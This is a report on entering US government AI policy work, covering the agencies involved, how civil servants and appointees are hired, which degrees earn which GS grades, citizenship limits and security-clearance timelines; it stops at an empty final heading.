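# Getting into government AI policy work: credentials, clearances, hiring and the years to seniority

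## Who makes AI policy in the US government and how people are appointed

AI policy is the laws, executive orders, budgets, technical standards and enforcement decisions through which a government shapes how companies and public agencies build and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of it comes from the federal government, which has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies and important parts of the chip supply chain. People who hope to influence AI policy from inside government need to know whether, if they start now, they can reach an influential post before officials make the main decisions about AI.

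The answer depends partly on how long a government career takes to mature and partly on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a named level of capability. These forecasts are best stated as probability distributions. The level discussed most often is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. Writers define that threshold differently, and their forecasts range from a few years to several decades. Many people who consider government work also consider technical alignment research, the scientific and engineering work of making AI systems behave as intended.

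This report focuses mainly on the US federal government because its own rules create the barriers to this work. Most posts require citizenship, and many require a security clearance. Agencies hire slowly, and most new staff start in a system of fixed grades.

### The institutions

*AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and its companion piece, *The US AI policy landscape*, recommend mostly the same places to work.

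| Institution | What it can do about AI |
|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), White House | Advise the president and bring agencies together on research and evaluation |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB), White House | Oversee agencies' budgets and regulations, and shape how agencies buy and use AI |
| National Security Council (NSC), White House | Coordinate security policy on AI across agencies |
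| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce | Decide which chips and other sensitive goods US companies may export, and to whom |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce | Test advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers |
| Department of Defense | Fund, buy and field military AI |
| Department of Energy | Oversee the national laboratories and their supercomputers |
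| Department of State | Negotiate with other governments over AI |
| Intelligence agencies | Track foreign AI programmes and AI-related security threats |
| Congress | Pass laws, set budgets and question officials |

The White House offices are small, with about 2,000 people in the Executive Office of the President out of roughly three million in the executive branch. These staff rely mostly on persuasion. They set priorities, draft the president's budget proposal and broker compromises among agencies. Their great advantage is speed, because a president can change policy overnight by executive order, while a bill with majority support can sit in Congress for months or years.

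President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Treasury, Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security were to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Commerce has only a consulting role, and the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence for new models. Someone who wants to work on the government's cyber testing of frontier models would therefore need to consider the NSA, with its clearances, at least as seriously as Commerce's CAISI.

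CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still has a wide official remit. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the center's new official name, it leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks and assesses foreign systems for hidden vulnerabilities. But the center has struggled this year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A new director lasted only days in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The center has also stopped publishing its research.

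Control of CAISI may be moving too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the heads of OSTP and the White House cyber office. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that an informal version of the plan was under way. Some critics fear that the White House will mute the center's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. 80,000 Hours' own warning that recommendations about particular agencies go out of date quickly looks well founded. An analyst who joined CAISI in March 2026 to work for a technical testing body in Commerce would have served under at least three heads by November, with the White House increasingly in charge.

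In October 2026 Trump added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, named after he instructed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* lists among the other members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, which means early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. An outsider who applies for an agency job now and waits months for a reply, as is common, will be too late to work on the report. The Justice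 Department has since formed its own task force to coordinate AI prosecutions and civil litigation. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's point of contact with Clayton's group.

The large sums are in other departments. *The US AI policy landscape* lists about $11 billion for autonomous military applications in 2024 and $1 billion for AI-enabled supercomputing, compared with $10 million for CAISI. Energy's share has probably become more important since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission, which joins the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform for research. People who care mainly about the safety of frontier models tend to overlook these departments, and 80,000 Hours recommends few Defense jobs because it sees significant potential for harm there. But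 officials who choose what the government buys partly determine what companies build.

Congress holds the strongest formal powers, since only Congress can pass national laws and appropriate money. It seldom passes stand-alone AI bills. Most policy changes are added to legislation that has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense authorisation act, so the people who matter are often the staff of the committees that write it. The Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee cover civilian AI. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees cover military and security uses. 80,000 Hours thinks people underrate the Appropriations committees, which control the funding for all of this. Congress also oversees federal agencies, and in August 2026 members began asking why CAISI's public reports had stopped.

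### Civil servants, political appointees and congressional staff

Career civil servants do most of the executive branch's work. Agencies hire them, generally through public vacancy announcements, and they stay when a new president takes office. Agencies can dismiss them or cut their positions, and most employees can appeal a dismissal. In 2026, however, the administration created Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career staff in policy-influencing posts whom it can remove without the usual appeals. AI policy jobs are obvious candidates for this category.

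By law, agencies may not consider party affiliation when hiring civil servants, but recent practice has made this separation less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes four essay questions that the administration's 2025 hiring plan added to vacancy announcements for all but the lowest grades. One asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. Some analysts call this political vetting. It is much milder than the vetting of political appointees, but applicants who object to the administration's AI policy will find the question awkward to answer honestly.

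Political appointees get their jobs from the White House and set the policy direction that civil servants mostly carry out. The executive branch has about 4,000 of them, including some 225 in the Executive Office of the President, and the most senior also need Senate confirmation. The president can dismiss them at will, and few outlast the administration. Party affiliation matters a great deal, and 80,000 Hours warns that for many roles even past donations can tie a person to one side.

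Appointees do not need to have worked their way up through the federal government. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, spent more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and later served as a US attorney in New York, before becoming intelligence director in August 2026. He has never been an AI researcher or a technology executive. One cabinet-level career proves little about the thousands of lower appointments, but it does show that a president may value a record in law, finance and security, and earlier service in the same president's administration, above knowledge of AI.

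Members of Congress hire their own staff, and committee leaders hire committee staff. These staffers have no civil service tenure. They can lose their jobs when their member loses an election or retires, and committee staff are also at risk when control of the chamber changes. Almost all of these jobs are partisan. Staff in a member's personal office cover many subjects, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting, so staffers commonly move from a personal office to a committee.

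A newcomer's party matters especially now. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that, on early counts, Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. They take control in January. The majority party chooses the committee chairs and decides which bills come up for a vote. For the next two years, Democrats will have the better openings in Congress, while Republicans will keep nearly all the political appointments in the executive branch. Civil service posts are formally open to members of both parties.

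80,000 Hours advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because reaching a senior role from there usually takes a long time. This is a careers adviser's judgement, not a measured result. The same guide also says that fairly junior staff can make a big difference because decision makers defer to the experts around them, which is in slight tension with this advice. Both could be true if a few junior posts have most of the influence. In that case, which office someone joins would matter more than whether the post is career or political.

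### Services, grades and ranks

Federal law sorts civilian employees into three services. The competitive service is the largest, with about 1.2 million people in September 2024. Its jobs are open to all applicants, and agencies fill them under OPM rules. The system dates to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which replaced a practice of giving out federal jobs largely by party loyalty and personal connection. The excepted service covers civilian jobs that agencies fill outside those rules. The NSA and the CIA hire this way, and most agencies hire lawyers this way, so two people who do similar AI analysis at Commerce and at the NSA may have gone through quite different application processes. The third, the Senior Executive Service (SES), consists mostly of career managers who rank just below the political appointees.

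Below the SES, most white-collar staff hold a grade on the General Schedule (GS), the pay and rank scale that runs from GS-1 to GS-15. Duties at a given grade vary by agency, but an office that writes export rules for AI chips might divide the work roughly like this:

- A GS-9 analyst reads companies' comments on a draft rule, checks the trade figures and writes a summary for a senior colleague to edit.
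- A GS-13 analyst writes the part of the rule that defines which chips it covers, and defends that definition in meetings with Defense and State.
- A GS-15 division chief assigns the drafting, settles disputes between the analysts and the lawyers, and approves the text before it goes up.
- An SES member runs the whole office, answers for its budget and staff, and puts the options to the appointee who makes the decision.

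Moving from the first of these jobs to the last usually takes many years. Not every agency uses the GS scale. NIST, for example, uses a few broad pay bands instead of the fifteen grades, so a job there may have no GS number.

### State governments

States offer a faster and less contested way in. Many state legislatures have one dominant party and so less gridlock, and their staffs are small and have little technical expertise, so one capable hire can have an outsized effect. State legislation can also be substantial. In September 2025 California's SB 53 imposed incident reporting and whistleblower protections on frontier AI developers, and New York followed with its RAISE Act. The main risk is that the federal government will block state laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws in June 2025, and in December Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy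 Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order that uses lawsuits and conditions on federal funding against state rules. A state staffer could spend two years on a law that a federal court or Congress then sets aside, though the experience would still count in an application for a federal job.

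## What law, policy and technical degrees are worth

A degree can meet a legal requirement for a job, or count in place of work experience and so raise the grade at which an agency hires someone. It can also show employers that a candidate is able, and provide knowledge and contacts. OPM publishes exact rules on requirements and grades. There is little data on the other benefits, and most of what people say about them is careers advice.

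### Posts that require a degree

Federal law forbids education requirements for jobs in the competitive service, according to OPM's *General Schedule Qualification Policies* (2022), the manual agencies use to decide who is eligible. The exception is for scientific, technical or professional jobs whose duties, in OPM's judgement, nobody could perform without a particular education.

The Office of Personnel Management sorts federal jobs into about 600 occupational series. Its *General Schedule Qualification Standards* places most general policy work, such as program analysis and intelligence, in an administrative group, where applicants can generally qualify on experience alone. *Data Analyst 0301*, a notice from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, states that one series in this group, miscellaneous administration and program work, has no degree requirement.

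Economists, foreign affairs specialists, engineers, computer scientists and data scientists belong to a professional group with stricter rules, and typically need a degree in the right major or a set amount of relevant coursework. Many job series also accept a mix of coursework and experience, and a few accept experience alone. A history graduate who taught herself machine learning could therefore qualify as a program analyst working on AI, but perhaps not as a computer scientist in the same office.

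These degree requirements are shrinking. OPM dropped them for information technology jobs in April 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026), and is rewriting the standards for every other job series.

OPM's grade tables do not apply to attorney posts, most of which are in the excepted service, because the attorney series is on none of OPM's lists of covered occupations. Agencies set the entry grades themselves. Applicants need a law degree and normally a licence to practise, and policy experience is not a substitute. The lawyers who advise Commerce on export rules or bring AI cases at Justice hold attorney posts. A law graduate who becomes a policy analyst instead comes under the ordinary tables, where the degree qualifies for a lower grade than its length would suggest.

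### The grade each degree can earn

The table below combines OPM's rules for administrative and professional posts. An applicant needs either the education or the experience.

| Grade | Education that can qualify alone | Experience that can qualify instead |
|---|---|---|
| GS-5 | Bachelor's degree | Three years of general experience, one of them at GS-4 level (administrative posts) |
| GS-7 | Bachelor's degree with superior academic achievement, or one year of graduate study | One year at GS-5 level |
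| GS-9 | Master's degree, two years of graduate study, or a related law degree | One year at GS-7 level |
| GS-11 | Doctorate or three years of study towards one; a master's degree for research posts | One year at GS-9 level |
| GS-12 | Doctorate, for research posts only | One year at GS-11 level |
| GS-13 to GS-15 | None | One year at the next lower grade's level |

Graduates can meet the "superior academic achievement" standard by finishing in the top third of their class, earning a sufficiently high grade average or belonging to a recognised honor society. Many good students can therefore start at GS-7 without graduate study.

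A degree alone can qualify an applicant for posts up to GS-11, or up to GS-12 if the work is mainly scientific research. Higher grades require experience, but it doesn't have to come from government. Someone who has spent one year at an AI company or think tank doing work as difficult as a GS-12's can qualify for a GS-13 post, however few years they have worked in total. Agencies are supposed to judge the work itself, not the applicant's former title or salary, and unpaid work counts as much as paid work.

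Under the rules, years of study count for almost as much as a finished degree. Three years of progressively advanced study towards a doctorate qualify a person for GS-11, as does the doctorate itself. But three years of law school lead only to GS-9 in an administrative post, because OPM classes the J.D. (Juris Doctor, the standard American law degree) as a first professional degree rather than a doctorate. An LL.M., a further law degree, can raise that to GS-11 if it relates to the job.

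Part-finished credentials may count for little. OPM lets applicants add the percentage of the required education they have to the percentage of the required experience, but it counts only graduate study beyond what the next lower grade requires. In one of its examples, an applicant for a GS-9 management analyst post has six months of experience at GS-7 level and one year of graduate school. The experience meets 50 per cent of the requirement, but the year of study adds nothing because it only covers what GS-7 already requires, so the applicant does not qualify.

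These are all minimum qualifications, so meeting them only makes an applicant eligible. The degree must also relate to the duties of the post, and for specialised work an agency may screen out applicants who have a degree but no experience. Someone with a foreign degree, such as a British master's, usually needs a report from a private evaluation service showing that it is equivalent to an American one.

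OPM may replace these tables. Its memorandum *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series* (Hinton, 2026) schedules new standards for publication through September 2027. Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) reported at the end of November that the review of more than 600 series had begun. Anyone who starts a two-year master's in autumn 2027 mainly to enter at GS-9 may find by graduation that OPM has replaced the rule they were relying on.

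### Years of study against years of work

Suppose a student finishes a bachelor's degree in political science in June 2027 with grades good enough for GS-7. If she took a federal analyst job immediately, she would have the experience to qualify for GS-9 after one year and GS-11 after two. If she spends those two years on a policy master's instead, she enters at GS-9 in 2029, one promotion behind where she might have been, having paid tuition and gone without a salary.

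The table below shows the same calculation for other degrees. The working columns show the highest grade a person could be eligible for after moving up at every opportunity.

| Years after the bachelor's degree | Work, starting at GS-5 | Work, starting at GS-7 | Study, then enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GS-7 | GS-9 | GS-9 with a one-year master's |
| 2 | GS-9 | GS-11 | GS-9 with a two-year master's |
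| 3 | GS-11 | GS-12 | GS-9 with a law degree (administrative post) |
| 5 | GS-13 | GS-14 | GS-11 with a doctorate, or GS-12 in research |

A one-year master's is the only degree that can put someone ahead of where they would be if they had worked instead, and it does so only for people who would otherwise start at GS-5. Anyone a leading graduate school would admit probably has the college grades to start at GS-7, and for them the master's is no better than working. A doctorate does worst, leaving its holder two or three steps behind where working would have put them.

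These figures overstate the advantage of working over going to graduate school, though. Promotion is never automatic, and a GS-14 after five years would be extraordinary. The comparison also assumes that an agency hires the student straight out of college, when she has little to distinguish her from other applicants. If she would otherwise spend two years applying without success, or working in a job unrelated to policy, the master's looks much better. The table shows only that the higher entry grade is a poor reason to go to graduate school.

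A recent change slightly helps people who already have degrees. OPM's *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026), a proposed rule, explains that most employees needed both a year of experience at the next lower level (or, in some cases, equivalent education) and 52 weeks at their current grade to be promoted. OPM abolished the 52-week requirement in October. The qualification standards remain in force, according to the official summary quoted in RedState's *Federal Personnel Office Shocks the System* (2026), an approving article in a conservative outlet. An analyst with only a bachelor's degree will therefore still generally need the year of experience. But someone with a doctorate who accepted a GS-7 job to get in should now be eligible for a GS-11 post without spending a year at each grade on the way.

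### The four degrees compared

Lengths and costs here are the usual ones at American universities.

| Degree | Length | Cost | Where it helps most | Where it adds little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy master's | Two years, sometimes one | Tuition, often with some aid, and lost salary | Analyst jobs at GS-9, and senior posts where employers prefer a graduate degree | Attorney and technical posts, junior jobs in Congress |
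| Law degree | Three years | Usually the highest tuition bill, and lost salary | Attorney posts, legal work for congressional committees | Testing AI models, analyst jobs that a master's would also open |
| Technical master's | One to two years | Tuition, which government scholarships sometimes cover in return for service, and lost salary | Computer science and data science posts, research posts at GS-11 | Jobs that consist mostly of negotiation and coordination |
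| Doctorate | Five years or more | Often no tuition in technical fields, but the most lost salary | Research posts at GS-12, fellowships for people with doctorates | Junior jobs in Congress, most political appointments |

The law degree is the easiest to judge because most of its formal value is in attorney posts. Anyone who wants to draft regulations as agency counsel or take companies to court needs one, but an aspiring analyst can get the same benefit from a two-year master's instead of three years of law school. Lawyers also have well-paid work outside government when the party they oppose holds the White House, and they can return later at a high level, as Jay Clayton did. But a graduate with large debts may find it hard to leave a law firm for a government salary.

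The value of a technical master's depends heavily on the first degree. It can give a humanities graduate the coursework that computer science posts require, which a policy degree would not. Someone with a bachelor's in computer science already qualifies for those posts, and the master's adds a higher entry grade and some additional knowledge.

A policy master's qualifies people for fewer jobs they couldn't otherwise get than a law or technical degree does, so most of its value has to come from contacts and reputation. A programme in Washington whose students work in agencies and congressional offices during term probably provides more of both than one elsewhere. But there are cheaper ways to get them. 80,000 Hours says that people learn much of how government works on the job, and that 20 to 30 informal conversations over coffee are a normal part of entering a new field in Washington. *The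 US AI policy landscape* rates a congressional internship highly for its contacts and tacit knowledge, even though interns spend much of their time answering phones.

A common compromise in careers advice is to work for one to three years before graduate school. Candidates then know which degree the jobs they want call for, and have some experience to combine with it. This advice also rests on practitioners' judgement, but the pay-grade rules give no reason to hurry into a master's.

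### Who gets the jobs

In the White House and Congress, employers' impressions of a degree matter more than OPM's tables, which do not cover political appointees or congressional staff. The most often cited figure, from *The US AI policy landscape*, is that 41 per cent of mid- and senior-level White House staff under President Biden had a degree from the Ivy League, a group of eight selective private universities in the northeastern United States. The guide uses this figure to support its advice that elite graduate degrees in law, policy or technical subjects can be highly valued there.

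The number only partly supports that advice. It covers White House staff in general, and the few who work on AI may differ. It counts where people studied, not the level of degree they earned, so a Yale bachelor's degree counts and a Berkeley doctorate does not. It also doesn't separate the effect of the degree from those of ability, family connections and campaign work, all of which are probably more common among Ivy League graduates than among other applicants. Finally, it describes one Democratic administration, and a president who distrusts elite universities might well choose differently. A candidate could reasonably conclude from this evidence that a famous university helps in some White Houses, but not that a second degree from one would repay its cost.

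OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argues that agencies should test skills directly instead of relying on the "sheepskin effect", in which a degree serves as a proxy for ability, according to MeriTalk. He has defended the hiring of Edward Coristine, a software developer in the cost-cutting effort known as the Department of Government Efficiency, after a federal employee objected that Coristine was a 19-year-old who had dropped out of Northwestern University. Coristine now works at the White House, Nextgov/FCW reported. Kupor's argument is sound, but Coristine's case is weak support for it because he arrived through a politically sponsored project, and most applicants without a degree have no such sponsor.

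Graduate degrees seem to matter less in Congress, at least at the start of a career. *The US AI policy landscape* notes that staff jobs there often require only a bachelor's degree and may offer faster advancement. The guide recommends these jobs particularly to people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years. Comparable figures on the education of AI staff in Congress or the agencies are hard to find, so claims that most of them have a particular degree deserve some suspicion.

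### The argument over doctorates

People who advise on careers in this field often discourage anyone set on policy work from doing a doctorate, mainly because of the time it takes. A doctorate begun in autumn 2027 would normally end in 2032 or later, and the student would spend most of those years away from Washington, learning to write for specialists and making mainly academic contacts. An analyst with a doctorate also enters at GS-11, a grade that a strong college graduate could in principle reach after two years of work.

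The usual exceptions are people who want to do research anyway, or who want a post that calls for the degree. Such posts include research jobs at GS-12 and many of the fellowships that place people in congressional offices and agencies. Many of these fellowships require an advanced degree, and some are meant for scientists with doctorates. Unlike a policy master's, a technical doctorate also keeps alignment research open as an alternative. Starting a doctorate is less risky than it looks, since a student who leaves after three years has the same GS-11 eligibility as one who finishes.

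80,000 Hours is more favourable to doctorates than the usual advice. It lists policy master's degrees, law degrees and relevant doctorates together as useful backgrounds, and says that senior roles often require or strongly prefer such degrees. This is advice from people who know the field, not a measured effect. Employers' preference for "a graduate degree" also doesn't show that a five-year doctorate is more useful than a two-year master's.

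Both sides think a technical doctorate makes more sense for a future evaluator of dangerous AI capabilities than for a future congressional staffer. They differ mostly about people who are unsure which job they want. For those people, the time a doctorate takes seems to settle the question in favor of a master's, which leaves them three more years to change course.

### Technical knowledge or policy training

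80,000 Hours also argues that work in industry or technical research is "often more valuable than a generic policy background", because it shows that a candidate understands the technology. The underlying claim is that Washington has many people with policy degrees but few who can tell whether a company's safety test is any good.

The government's hiring plans are consistent with this claim but don't prove it. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans* describes July 2026 guidance that requires agencies to include dedicated plans for recruiting in AI, cybersecurity, software engineering and data science. This is evidence of demand, but not of how many qualified people apply or how hard they are to find compared with good policy analysts. Much of the demand is also for people who will help agencies use AI in their own work. A data scientist who builds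 a system to process benefit claims fills a technical gap but has no more say over the regulation of frontier models than other civil servants do.

Technical depth helps in a policy job only up to a point. 80,000 Hours says that candidates need enough fluency to engage seriously with the technology but need not be leading researchers, and it rates political and relationship skills as highly as subject knowledge. An official who negotiates chip controls with an allied government can't succeed without the other delegation's trust. She also has to know why memory bandwidth matters, but she doesn't have to be able to design the chip.

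The scarcity argument is therefore strongest for evaluation and standards work, and weaker for Congress and the White House. It also supports gaining technical knowledge, though not necessarily through a technical degree. Someone who already has a computer science degree would probably gain more from two years of testing models at a company or research group than from a second degree, since that work can count towards grades above GS-11 and gives an employer concrete experience to ask about. A political science graduate with no technical background has a better reason to go back to university.

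## Citizenship rules and security clearances

Experience can often substitute for a degree in federal hiring, but rarely for US citizenship. Non-citizens cannot compete for most executive branch jobs, and only citizens can hold a full security clearance, which is a formal finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Citizens who apply for a clearance usually wait a long time, sometimes most of a year, but the government approves nearly everyone who reaches a final decision.

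### Which federal jobs non-citizens can take

The main restriction is *Executive Order 11935* (Ford, 1976), which limited the competitive service to citizens and nationals of the United States. (Most nationals who are not citizens come from American Samoa.) Three months earlier, in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, the Supreme Court had struck down a similar ban because the Civil Service Commission had imposed it without an adequate reason of its own. The justices left open whether a president could impose one. President Gerald Ford then did so, arguing that keeping the long-standing policy was in the national interest.

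The current regulation, *Citizenship*, lets OPM make exceptions in specific cases or for temporary appointments, but agencies may use them only when they can find no qualified citizen. A non-citizen hired this way receives an excepted appointment and cannot move to another competitive post, even by promotion, unless the agency again fails to find a qualified citizen. Plenty of qualified citizens want to be AI policy analysts, so the exception is almost useless for those jobs, though it might help a specialist in a narrow branch of chip design.

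OPM's *Citizenship Requirements for Employment* adds two conditions. Immigration law must allow the person to work, and the annual appropriations act must allow the agency to pay them. The act's usual wording bars agencies from paying non-citizens who work in the continental United States. The main exceptions are for green-card holders seeking citizenship, and for refugees and people with asylum who have declared that they intend to become citizens. Unlike Ford's order, this ban covers the excepted service. A green-card holder could therefore take some excepted posts if the agency's own rules allowed it, but the NSA and the CIA hire only citizens.

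Congress is more open to noncitizens because its staff are outside the competitive service, so the pay ban applies to them but Ford's order does not. Green-card holders who are seeking citizenship can draw a congressional salary, but they can lose this exception if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. People on student or work visas generally cannot be paid. 80,000 Hours warns that these jobs are even harder for green-card holders to get than for citizens.

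People on visas can still work on AI policy outside the federal government. Many think tanks employ non-citizens, and those that qualify as nonprofit research organisations can sponsor H-1B work visas without the annual lottery. AI companies and universities also sponsor visas. State governments set their own hiring rules, and some contractors do unclassified research for federal agencies. A British researcher at a Washington think tank can write a proposal and explain it to the committee staff who draft the bill, but she can't join that staff until she has a green card.

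### The years to naturalisation

Permanent residents can normally become citizens after five years, or after three if they have been married to and living with a citizen throughout. They can apply up to 90 days early. The table below assumes that the oath comes eight months after the application and that a Top Secret clearance takes another eight months, roughly the current average for contractors. It also assumes that an employer is ready to sponsor the new citizen immediately.

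| Situation | Applies for citizenship | Becomes a citizen | Could have a Top Secret clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green card since January 2025 | October 2029 | June 2030 | February 2031 |
| Green card from January 2027, already married to a citizen | October 2029 | June 2030 | February 2031 |
| Green card from January 2027 | October 2031 | June 2032 | February 2033 |
| Student visa from autumn 2027, green card from June 2032 | March 2037 | November 2037 | July 2038 |

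The student in the last row finishes a two-year master's in 2029 and gets a green card through an employer three years later. Many people would wait much longer because the law caps the number of green cards for each country of birth. Applicants born in India can wait more than a decade in the common employment categories.

Foreign students who want to be inside a government within ten years have good reason to consider working for their own. French and British graduates face no nationality barrier at home, and both countries have AI policy jobs. Aiming for the US government makes more sense for people who already have a green card or would be happy to spend those years at a think tank or company.

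### How a clearance works

The government classifies information as Secret if its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and as Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is mostly intelligence that could reveal sources or methods. People who handle it generally need a Top Secret investigation plus separate approval for each compartment, and some agencies also require a polygraph. The Department of Energy's L and Q clearances roughly match Secret and Top Secret.

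GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, describes the main phases. For a new applicant they work like this:

1. An agency, or a contractor with approval for classified work, chooses someone for a job that needs access and sponsors them.
2. The applicant completes a questionnaire, still usually the Standard Form 86. It covers past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, finances, drug use and any police record.
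3. Investigators check the answers against records and, for higher levels, interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95 per cent of federal background investigations.
4. Adjudicators weigh the results against thirteen published guidelines and grant or deny eligibility. Most agencies do this for their own employees.
5. The government enrols the person in continuous vetting, which runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records for as long as they hold the position.

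People can't apply for a security clearance on their own, because access depends on what the job requires as well as on whether the person is trustworthy. A student therefore can't get cleared in advance to look more attractive to the NSA. The closest option is an internship for which an agency sponsors a clearance.

Many people start work before the process ends, because an agency can make a preliminary determination after reviewing the form, the fingerprints and the most informative record checks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, estimates that about 80 per cent of workers can start this way. That figure is weak evidence about AI policy jobs, because only about half of agencies had responded in the previous quarter and the count includes low-risk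 jobs at places like the Department of Agriculture that involve no secrets.

New hires can also start work before they are allowed to see classified material. An interim clearance gives temporary access to some of it, but seldom to compartmented intelligence. A new analyst might spend her first six months working from public documents, unable to join the classified meetings where her colleagues discuss the main problem.

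### How long it takes

There is no single official processing time. The figures below are averages, in days, from different groups of people and different methods.

| What the figure covers | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process, all cases (latest) | 197 | 243 |
| Contractors, whole process, fastest 90 per cent (October to December 2025) | 156 | 227 |
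| Government-wide, whole process, fastest 90 per cent (January to March 2026) | 85 | 148 |
| Government-wide target for the whole process | 40 | 75 |
| Investigation only, fastest 90 per cent (April to June 2026) | 49 | 67 |
| Investigation only, all cases (April to June 2026) | 57 | 82 |

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, reported the latest contractor figures, which come from DCSA. Its *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives the earlier ones. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives the other figures.

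Average clearance times are much longer for contractors than government-wide, partly because the government-wide figure includes a very large number of military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*, 2026). Neither figure describes a 28-year-old civilian analyst with two foreign degrees especially well, but she should probably plan for the contractor one.

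The contractor average for Top Secret breaks down into 20 days to initiate the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate, so more than half of the wait comes after the investigation ends. If an applicant submitted her form on 4 January 2027 and her case took exactly that long, the investigation would start on 24 January and finish on 1 May, and she would get a decision on 4 September.

Adjudication became the slowest phase partly because DCSA worked through its backlog of investigations and passed the cases to adjudicators. NISPPAC (2026), an advisory committee of officials and contractors, heard in March that 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases were waiting for adjudication. DCSA expected quick progress on the simple cases, but adjudication still took longer than investigation in the later averages.

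In 2004, Congress set a target for agencies to decide the fastest 90 per cent of clearance cases within an average of 60 days, with 40 for the investigation and 20 for adjudication. At the end of 2025, contractors' Top Secret cases took more than three times as long by the same measure. GAO found that agencies had missed their timeliness goals in nearly every phase, and that initial Top Secret clearances had generally taken longer each year from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

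#### The slow cases

Until this year, officials usually reported investigation times for only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. The council has now also published averages for all cases, so the average for the slowest tenth can be estimated. High-risk investigations average 67 days for the fastest 90 per cent and 82 days overall, so the slowest tenth must average about 217 days. The same calculation gives about 129 days for moderate-risk cases. These estimates cover only the investigation, and difficult cases probably take longer to adjudicate too.

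A disputed clearance case can take two years. In Harvey's *ISCR Case No. 25-00962* (2026), a contractor's employee completed the clearance application in May 2024. In October 2025, DCSA sent a statement of reasons, which explains why it may deny a clearance. The judge denied eligibility in June 2026, 25 months after the application.

#### What the figures leave out

Even the averages that cover all cases can miss part of the wait. GAO found that the old official measure started when the applicant submitted the form, so it left out the three to ten days people typically spend completing it and the two to five days they may need to correct it. Officials planned to include that time from fiscal year 2026. No measure includes the weeks before an employer decides to sponsor someone. Contractors also complained to the advisory committee about delays in compartmented access, which can continue after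 a person has a Top Secret clearance.

The older data are also unreliable. GAO checked 42 timeliness statistics from 2024 and found 36 wrong. Most of the errors came from DCSA, which discarded the slowest tenth of cases separately in each phase instead of using the same set of cases throughout. This made the process from 2020 to 2024 look faster than it was. Revisions continue, and Jones noticed in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council had quietly changed one quarter's average for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92.

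#### Whether reform is working

Trusted Workforce 2.0, the reform programme that began in 2018, has made investigations faster. DCSA's pending cases fell by 56 per cent between January and the end of 2025, to about 117,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026). In early 2026 investigations were the fastest in more than a decade.

The number of pending cases has since grown again. The council's two documents for April to June 2026 give different totals, 121,000 and more than 152,000, but both show an increase. Continuous vetting is one reason, as cases in which an automated alert needs an investigator's attention tripled during the quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. The council rates its own progress on speed as only "fair".

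Other changes should help with simple cases. Software now decides some of them for 39 of a planned 68 agencies, which saves weeks. A shorter questionnaire is in early use, and the council wants it to replace the old forms for everyone by September 2027. Jay Clayton oversees clearance policy as director of national intelligence and also leads the Super Intelligence Force, so he has the authority and a reason to speed up clearances for AI staff, but there is no sign yet of a special process for them.

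### What delays or sinks an application

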